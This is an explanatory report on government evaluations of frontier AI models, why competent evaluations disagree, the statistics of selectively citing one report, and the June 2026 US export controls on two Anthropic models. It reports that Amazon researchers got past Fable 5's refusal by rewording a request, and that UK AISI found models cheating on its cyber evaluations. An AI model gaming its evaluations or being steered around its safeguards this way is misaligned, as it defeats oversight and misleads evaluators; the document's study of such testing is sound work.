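# Disclosure of government-commissioned AI evaluations and developers' access to them

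## Government evaluations of AI models and the question of unused reports

An evaluation of an AI model is a structured test, with a written result, of what the model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Governments now evaluate frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest level of capability at the time, because officials fear that such a model could help someone break into computer networks or build a weapon. Often more than one team tests the same model, and teams that use different methods can reach different conclusions. An agency may then restrict the model and cite only one of the reports. The developer will want to see the others, but whether it can depends on the law of administrative procedure, constitutional rights and official secrecy, and the answer differs between the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom.

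### What an evaluation measures and what a full report contains

A capability test measures whether a model can do a task. A safeguard test measures whether the developer's protections, such as trained refusals and filters, keep users from getting harmful help. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, produced both kinds of result. The data company Scale AI built it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing office, and published it in October 2026. Its questions are "dual-use", meaning the same answer could help a legitimate chemist or a poisoner. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models through the test. The models got about half the answers right, and the best got about 67%. They also answered most of the questions they had marked as potentially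 dual-use. An official would worry less after seeing only the accuracy figures than after seeing only the refusal figures.

A score alone leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it. A full report identifies the exact version of the model, since developers update their models often and sometimes give evaluators a version with the safeguards removed. It also lists the tools the model had, such as a web browser or a place to run code, and the number of attempts the testers allowed. A model that succeeds at a task once in twenty tries on average will probably fail if given a single attempt, but has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts. Evaluators use the word "elicitation" for the effort and tools used to bring out a model's full ability.

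A full report should also include transcripts, the step-by-step logs of each attempt. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to test AI agents, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. Testers who check only whether the booking went through can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

Finally, a reader needs a comparison with other models, because a danger already present in many products on the market is a weak reason to restrict one more. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a public example, a 21-page report on an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI judged the model's general ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier, and its hacking ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. It called the model's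 performance on safeguards and security mixed.

Evaluation methods are still unsettled. On 24 November 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department institute that houses CAISI, opened its draft guide *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for public comment until 22 February. "Uplift" is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. While the guidance is a draft, two competent teams can test the same model quite differently without breaking any rule.

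### Who tests models for governments

Some of the testers are government employees. In May 2026 CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Outside organisations do part of the work under research agreements, as Scale AI did with DualChem. Other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes its formation in November 2024. Its first members were the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA); the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, which carry out joint risk assessments and try to make models misbehave. A report on a developer's model may therefore be held by an agency the developer has never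 dealt with.

Allied governments have their own institutes. On 30 October 2026, Japan's AI Safety Institute published a test of how well GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model, writes attack code. The institute found that the model was more than twice as capable at this as its predecessor, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

Developers also test their own models, and officials may ask for the results. A commissioned evaluation is any evaluation that a government body carries out, pays for or asks another party to conduct. This includes tests that a company runs at an agency's request, but not tests that it ran for its own purposes and later handed over, even though the same official may see both. The developer has its own copy of the results in either case.

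### CAISI, UK AISI and their agreements with developers

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up after a 2023 executive order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. In autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Nearly every relevant document from 2025 and 2026 uses the name CAISI.

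The office has expertise but no power to compel anyone. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, its mission is to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to it, and describes its part in the June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models as peripheral. The White House removed the office's new director within days in April 2026, and his replacement resigned some months later. In November, two former officials told AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted by AP worry that officials could alter or mute the findings, while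 others think that closeness to the president might bring the office more money and standing.

In August 2024 the institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, under which it was to receive major new models before and after public release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says of the results only that the institute "plans to provide feedback" to the two companies on possible safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and announced that it had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* also says that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards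 and that the agreements allow testing in classified environments. It is again vague about results, saying that the agreements "support information-sharing" and drive "voluntary product improvements".

Feedback of this kind can help an engineer fix a flaw, but neither announcement includes a promise to hand over a complete report, let alone every report. The 2024 agreements also provided for no public transparency on testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

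Like CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests models but cannot regulate them. Transformer put its funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times, and judged it more influential inside its own government, where it works with agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. The two institutes have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model testing, so each may see the other's results. Developers also publish UK AISI's findings. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none from CAISI. Outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI found fewer flaws or its findings stayed private.

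### The June 2026 executive order and the halt to publication

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. As part of this work, the Director of the NSA was to decide, after consulting other officials, when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model meets that description, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

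The order left the agencies to set the threshold for a covered frontier model. It is also narrow, with a benchmark that concerns hacking, where test results are fairly objective because a model either exploits a flaw or does not. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) praises the focus on hacking but criticises the decision to keep the review voluntary, since developers can decline to take part. An earlier draft of the order had a 90-day review window.

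The order tells agencies to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to officials. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer that never receives its own assessment cannot sue under the sharing clause. However, the order does not displace other law, and agencies must carry it out "consistent with applicable law", so any right to see a report has to come from a statute, the Constitution or a court's own rules.

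The administration finished the framework by the beginning of August 2026 and has not published it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to release a review's results or even disclose that the review took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, voluntarily disclosed that the company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process productive. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government has also declined to produce key documents on the framework in a suit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy.

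CAISI's public reporting shrank at about the same time. In the week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. They had also told it to take down its May announcement of new agreements. Hindustan Times carried the report as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI went on testing models internally. There was at least one exception to the halt, an assessment of GLM-5.2 dated 8 July, but that was a Chinese model that anyone could download. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and in November AP still described the office as no longer publishing its research.

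By late 2026, neither the public nor Congress could read most of the US government's evaluations of American models. The public record does not show how much of each evaluation the developers received.

### Reports A, B and C

In a hypothetical case, a developer sells a frontier model to the public, and an agency uses its legal power to order the developer to withdraw the model until its safeguards improve. When the responsible official signs the order, the government holds three evaluations of the model that it commissioned.

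The agency's own testers wrote Report A. They used a version of the model without safeguards, gave it a full set of hacking tools and many attempts at each task, and watched it break into a simulated company network without human help. They concluded that the model is dangerous. The agency cites Report A in the order as the basis for its decision.

The agency paid an outside contractor to write Report B. The contractor tested the version that customers use. It refused nearly all the harmful requests and did about as well on the remaining tasks as products already on sale, so the contractor's conclusion was favourable. Staff put Report B in the official's briefing folder, but the order contains no reference to it.

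Report C comes from a separate testing office, which worked with a security agency and used some classified tasks, so parts of the report are classified. The report never left the testing office, and the official signed without seeing it. The developer, which supplied the model, may suspect that Report C exists but does not know what the testers concluded.

| | Report A | Report B | Report C |
|---|---|---|---|
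| Conclusion | Model is dangerous | Favourable | Unknown to the developer |
| Before the decision-maker? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Given as a basis for the decision? | Yes | No | No |
| Term | Relied-on report | Considered report; also unused | Unused report |

Reports B and C could have gone unused without anyone acting in bad faith. The official may have thought Report B irrelevant because a determined attacker will get around safeguards, and the testing office may have withheld Report C because it was unfinished or too sensitive to share. The developer can answer that the public only uses the model with its safeguards on, which is the version Report B covers, and that an agency free to pick one report out of three can justify almost any decision.

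Whether a report was relied on, considered or merely commissioned matters because the arguments for disclosure do not apply equally to all three. One argument is that a party should see whatever influenced the official's decision against it. This clearly applies to Report A, which the official relied on, and less clearly to Report B, since an official can consider a report without being influenced by it. It does not apply to Report C, which was only commissioned. Another argument is that a government should not withhold evidence favourable to the party it is restricting. If Report C is favourable, this argument applies to it whether or not the official read it.

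### Rules, orders and review by a court

US federal agencies act mostly under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which divides their decisions into rulemaking and adjudication. In rulemaking, an agency makes a general rule for the future, such as one requiring certain safeguards for every model above a certain test score. It normally publishes a proposal, takes written comments from anyone, and explains the final rule. In adjudication, an agency decides one party's case and issues an order, as it did with the developer in the example. Some statutes require a trial-like hearing before such an order, but most adjudication is far less formal.

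In judicial review, a party harmed by the decision asks a court to set it aside. The judges ask whether the agency had the legal power to act, followed the required procedure and gave a reasonable explanation in light of the evidence. They do not test the model again or choose the evaluator they trust most. They normally rely on the administrative record, which is the material before the agency when it decided. If the agency leaves Reports B and C out of the record, the judges may never learn that either exists.

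Review also requires a decision that can be challenged, and a developer that delays a release at officials' request under a voluntary framework will usually have no order to challenge, whatever the reports contained.

### Disclosure to the developer and disclosure to the public

A developer that wants to contest Report A, or to fix the flaw in it, needs the model version, the elicitation methods and the transcripts. It can receive these under confidentiality terms. A summary is often enough for outsiders who want to know whether officials are acting sensibly. Unlike confidential sharing, full publication can show attackers where a model is weak and expose the developer's trade secrets. It can also spoil the test, because developers can train later models on the published questions. Scale AI's head of policy told FedScoop that the company kept DualChem's data private for this last reason.

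An agency can therefore publish its findings without giving the developer feedback, or give feedback without publishing. The June 2026 instruction to CAISI concerned publication and, as reported, did not cover the feedback that the office gives to companies. Developers do not always favor publication either. The developer in the example would be glad to see Report B made public but would much prefer that Report A stayed unpublished.

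Public disclosure and developer access also follow different legal routes. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may request agency records, subject to exemptions, and the developer ordinarily has no greater right to them than a journalist or a competitor. A developer's right to see the evidence as a party to a case does not extend to anyone else, and a court can attach conditions to it, such as allowing only the developer's lawyers to read the document.

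## How the choice among evaluations can change a decision

Two evaluations of the same model can reach opposite conclusions even if neither team made a mistake, because the results depend partly on the testers' choices. An official who has several evaluations can therefore make the case for a restriction look stronger or weaker by choosing which one to cite.

### Why competent evaluations disagree

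Testers usually stop an attempt after a set number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI and the security company Irregular both raised this limit far above the usual level on hacking tasks, and recent models performed better. According to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after testers raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. To show why this matters to officials, the institute described a hypothetical model whose success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, which could put it over a threshold for dangerous capability. Testers can afford the higher limit, since an average attempt costs about $10.

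In *More compute, more capability*, UK AISI later estimated the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by the hours a human expert would need. For the most capable models, the estimate rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the token limit is raised from 2.5 million to 50 million. An agency could truthfully cite either estimate.

Raising a model's token limit improves scores much more on some evaluations than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, going from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points. Feedback also made a difference on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level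 questions, where resubmitting answers added about 25 points when testers told the model whether each answer was right, and about 9 when they did not.

Two teams can also count the same attempts differently. Many evaluators report "pass@k", which *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines as the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, compiles the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model first given only to selected organisations. The benchmarks it covers use very different values of k. UK AISI reports the average success rate of a single attempt, while OpenAI has reported pass@12 on its hacking puzzles. A model that usually fails but sometimes succeeds will score far higher under pass@12.

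Evaluators also differ on what they count as a success. In CyberGym, a model must use a known flaw to crash a program. Frontier models cause some crash at least 95% of the time, but the benchmark counts only crashes from that flaw. A model may also pass without doing the task. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a team that does not read the transcripts may count cheating as success.

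Sometimes two teams have tested different versions of a model under the same name. In April 2026 UK AISI ran Mythos Preview through The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small company network, and Cooling Tower, a simulation involving industrial equipment. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the first in 3 of 10 attempts and never finished the second. UK AISI then received a newer version, and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the first in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, luck could account for part of the gap, but the newer version was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower. Epoch AI traced some of the public argument about Mythos Preview to the difference between versions, because people who thought it no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5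 were sometimes citing tests of an early version.

Safeguards can make two reports differ even more. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, up from 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do therefore ask for a version without these safeguards. Whether they get one depends on the developer, because outside evaluators have mostly tested models through a developer's remote interface (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*).

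Finally, a team can choose whether to test weaker models on the same task. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it presented software flaws that the model had found. Stanislav Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, reported that small, cheap models "recovered much of the same analysis". Fort's company, AISLE, sells a security product and has a commercial interest in showing that the largest model isn't necessary. It also gave the models a lot of help, including the relevant piece of code and hints about the kind of flaw. According to the essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, all eight models found the simpler of two flaws with this help, but only one fully identified the subtler one.

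In *Needles and haystacks*, the security company Semgrep gave models much less help. When it pointed them to the right file, none found the flaw, and when it pointed them to the exact function, none found it reliably. An official could cite AISLE to argue that Mythos Preview was nothing special, or Semgrep to argue for restricting it.

### Two evaluations of GPT-6 Astra

On 1 December 2026 UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network to date. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps and gave it strong defences and no deliberate way in. A model had to obtain a scrambled form of the password for the research network's chief administrator account. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed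 run, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, also succeeded every time, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11, not counting one that an unrelated technical fault cut short. The number of runs was small. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass.

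A misconfigured router in the test let the models disguise their traffic as internal, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no passwords. UK AISI called this a position of "assumed compromise", meaning that the attacker already has a foothold. The institute's own review had missed the error, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The next version of the test will fix the error and try models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

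The head start does not explain the whole result, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range. But it means the runs show only that the newer models can get from a foothold to control of a well-defended network, not that they can get the foothold themselves. UK AISI also ran the test with the models' safeguards off, a Windows protection for stored passwords disabled, and no human defenders watching.

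Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra as well, on three sets of challenges. In one of them, FrontierCyber, models try to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's success rate on hard challenges was 39%, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" tier.

UK AISI and Irregular both found a large jump in the model's ability, and their results are compatible. But an agency that held both reports could give readers very different ideas of the model, depending on which one it quoted. In UK AISI's report, the model beat the hardest test in every completed run, while in Irregular's it failed all of the hardest challenges.

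### How selection changes the odds

Even honestly run tests can mislead if someone chooses which to cite after seeing the results. Suppose that a model is safe, and that each test has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging it as dangerous. If an agency runs five independent tests, the chance that all five give the right answer is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 41%. An agency that cites only the alarm has reported a real test accurately, but its readers will think a mistake much less likely than it was.

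The same selection affects how worried a reader should be. If 2,000 of 10,000 models (20%) are dangerous, a test that catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones will flag 1,600 dangerous models and 800 safe ones. A model that tests positive therefore has a 67% chance of being dangerous (1,600 in 2,400).

If all 2,400 flagged models take two more independent tests of the same quality, some dangerous models will pass both. Each test misses 20% of dangerous models, so 4% of the 1,600 dangerous models, or 64, will pass both. Each test clears 90% of safe models, so 81% of the 800 safe models, or 648, will pass both. Only 64 of the 712 models with one positive and two negative results are dangerous, which is about 9%.

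| What the reader knows | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| No test results | 20% |
| One positive test | 67% |
| One positive and one negative | 31% |
| One positive and two negatives | 9% |
| Three tests, at least one positive, other results withheld | 48% |

The last row applies to a reader who knows that the agency ran three tests and would have cited any positive it got. The chance of at least one positive in three tests is 99% for a dangerous model and 27% for a safe one. A cited positive should therefore worry this reader less than if the agency had run only one test, even if the reader hasn't seen the other two reports. This is a reason to disclose that other evaluations exist, even where an agency has good grounds to keep their contents secret.

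An official who restricts models only when danger is more likely than not would restrict a model at 67% but not at 9%. Another official might restrict it at 9% because the possible harm is so severe. That can be reasonable, but it needs a different explanation from the one a reader of only the positive report would assume.

These calculations overstate the effect of hidden reports, because they assume that the tests are independent, and real tests share methods. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly, using the same tasks and one set of scores. Epoch AI found results on one of Irregular's benchmarks in the safety documents of several competing developers. Teams that use the same tasks, tools and token limits will tend to make the same mistakes. If five tests always agreed, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 10%, the same as for a single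 test. If two negative tests always agreed, the second would add no information, and the chance that the model is dangerous would be 31% instead of 9%. Most real cases lie between independence and complete agreement, and nobody can say where without knowing how each team ran its test. The accuracy percentages are also invented, so a developer could not use them in court as an estimate for its own model.

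### Showing a capability and failing to show one

An official who cited only Report A has a good objection to the calculation above. A medical test gives an indirect sign of a disease, but when a model breaks into a network, the testers see the dangerous capability directly. Ten failures elsewhere do not change the fact that the model can do it. In the calculation, this argument amounts to setting the rate of false alarms to zero, so the chance of danger after one positive is 100%, however many negative reports the agency holds.

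Evaluators follow the same logic when they word their findings. After Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, UK AISI wrote that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks. When the model failed Cooling Tower, the institute warned that it might still be good at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the office part of the network. The institute also presented the Zero Energy results as a minimum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

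Failures are weak evidence partly because they can happen by chance. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. Failures are also weak evidence when the testers stopped too early. No model that UK AISI tested could finish The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens, so a contractor that stopped at 10 million would have reported a failure whichever of those models it tested. A failure deserves more weight if the success rate had stopped rising well before the token limit, although McFadyen and colleagues caution that a different setup might still have produced better results.

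The official's answer works for the claim that the model can do something at all. An unused report can rebut that claim only by showing that the success was not genuine. For instance, its transcripts might reveal that the model cheated, that the scoring was wrong, or that a setup error like the one in Zero Energy helped the model succeed. For this, the developer needs the logs and configuration files more than it needs another team's failures.

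However, orders often rest on more than whether a model can do something at all. An agency may say that a model does something reliably, and failed attempts are relevant to that claim. If one team saw 2 successes in 20 attempts and another, testing the same version in the same way, saw none in 30, combining the results lowers the best estimate of the success rate from 10% to 4%. How much this drop matters depends on the cost of an attempt. At $10 each, a success would cost an attacker about $100 at the higher rate and $250 at the lower one, and neither sum would deter a serious criminal. Reliability matters more when a failed attempt alerts the victim.

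An agency may also say that the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. A report the agency did not cite can fully rebut this by showing that other models do the same, without disputing any result in the cited report. Such comparisons also matter in the dispute over the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models. Their strength as evidence can change within months. In April 2026, Mythos Preview was the only model that had finished a test called The Last Ones. By July, four publicly available closed models had also finished it. So had Kimi K3, in 1 of 10 attempts, and its developer was about to release that model for anyone to download. A finding that a model can finish this test was therefore a much better reason to restrict it in April than in August.

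In the example, the order depends on the safeguards, and only Report B includes tests of them. Report B does not refute Report A's finding about the unprotected model, but it is the better evidence on the safeguards, provided that the contractor tried hard to get around them. If the contractor only sent harmful requests and counted the refusals, the agency could fairly reply that an attacker would be more persistent.

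## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and within hours Anthropic disabled both for all customers worldwide. Government and private testers had already examined the models, but the department did not name any evaluation as the basis for its order. Outsiders have had to infer what officials relied on from two letters, a congressional hearing, Anthropic's statements and press reports that often depend on unnamed sources.

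### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. The company was already on poor terms with the administration because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after a contract dispute. Officials had also considered export controls before the release because Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos. According to Duncan's *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (2026), they held off when Anthropic revoked that access.

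Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 within days of its release and reported a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model to get round its safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Two people familiar with Amazon told them that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call already scheduled about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

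Accounts conflict over what happened on Friday 12 June. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

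Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export licence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use such a letter to impose a licence requirement immediately, without first publishing a proposed rule for comment. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that BIS had earlier used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any destination abroad or to any foreign national, including those working for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

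News organisations that obtained the letter described its reasoning differently. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that he acted because officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The two reports are compatible if Lutnick named a type of risk without giving evidence for it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the regulation he invoked lets BIS require a licence where there is an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to military intelligence, and that nobody had used that ground before for a worldwide requirement covering every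 foreign person. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the order within weeks.

On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place", and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the department had evaluated "diversion risks". Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction even though it had more safeguards. Mythos 5 may have come back first because diversion is easier to control with a short list of approved users, but Lutnick did not give that reason.

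On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's "evaluation of the diversion risks now presented" by them. The department published no such evaluation, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) noted that it was not immediately clear what had changed officials' minds. Anthropic described one change in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks suspect ones, which stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but would also block more harmless coding requests to Fable 5. Access returned on 1 July.

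### The evaluations behind the dispute

The earliest evaluations took place before Fable 5's release. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the order, Anthropic wrote that the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the model's safeguards. It said none of them had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic did not say which US agencies took part or how many hours each group spent.

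It is also unclear what the government made of those results. Two accounts, both from Anthropic's side, differ. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. A source close to the company told Axios only that Anthropic had notified the government several times of the planned release and that the government had not objected. Officials who approved the release would presumably have seen some test results, but officials who merely did not object may never have looked at any.

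Amazon's report is not public. The fullest independent description is by Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, who received a copy from Anthropic. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that Amazon's researchers gave code to Fable 5, Mythos and another Anthropic model, Opus. Some of it was open-source code with publicly known flaws, and some was new code in which the researchers had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems. The researchers got past the refusal by rewording the request, then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing repairs.

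Moussouris concluded that this was ordinary defensive work, which any capable model must be able to do, and that it should never have led to an export control. She helped renegotiate an international agreement on controls over hacking software and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison 2026). But Anthropic chose her to read the report, and other experts cannot check her conclusions against it. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, but the letter is weaker evidence about the report because Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read it.

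On 12 June Anthropic mentioned a few minor flaws that were already known. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how a flaw could be exploited, which sounds more like what worried officials. By then Anthropic had also run the same tests on other models. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model tested, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

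These comparisons are good evidence that the results in Amazon's report added little to what an attacker could already do. They are weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because someone using the same wording on a harder target might get help from Fable 5 that no weaker model could give. Anthropic did not report testing this. It says the technique reached only a "safety margin" of probably harmless tasks, which the classifiers block as a precaution. Anthropic supplied no transcripts or numbers of attempts with the comparisons, so an outside evaluator could not check them.

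There is also no accepted measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed scoring each one on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little work it takes to use and how easily someone could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first two. It could score higher on discoverability, because rewording a refused request takes no special knowledge. An official concerned mainly with how easy the bypass was could therefore judge the same report very differently from a company concerned mainly with what the bypass produced.

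Transformer reported that CAISI "seems to have tested the model itself days before it was taken offline" and that its head at the time, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities, but that this work had little influence on the decision to issue the order. Because the model was on sale for only three days, the test could have come before or after the release. It may have been the US government's part of the pre-release testing rather than a separate evaluation. No result is public.

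At least part of the last evaluation came after the order. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Anthropic built the new safeguards in response to the order, so CAISI must have tested them afterwards, but it could have tested the old ones earlier. If Anthropic reported CAISI's view accurately, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that were in place when Lutnick signed the order. That would not make the order irrational, since strong safeguards can still have a gap, but it would be evidence in Anthropic's favour on a central point. The public has only Anthropic's word for CAISI's view, because officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

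### The government's account and Anthropic's

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser and by then co-chair of the president's science advisory council, gave the government's side on X the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused when officials then asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the administration issued the order "reluctantly" and denied any link to its earlier disputes with the company. He argued that a bypass that lets the public use a cyberweapon is serious. He presented this account as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so it is partly second-hand.

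Unnamed officials gave other reasons. One told Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, a concern that would remain even if Fable 5 had no jailbreak. Semafor's sources said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access. According to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reported that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to officials' concerns. A source close to Anthropic told the same outlet that the company had received no details and had never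 refused to fix anything.

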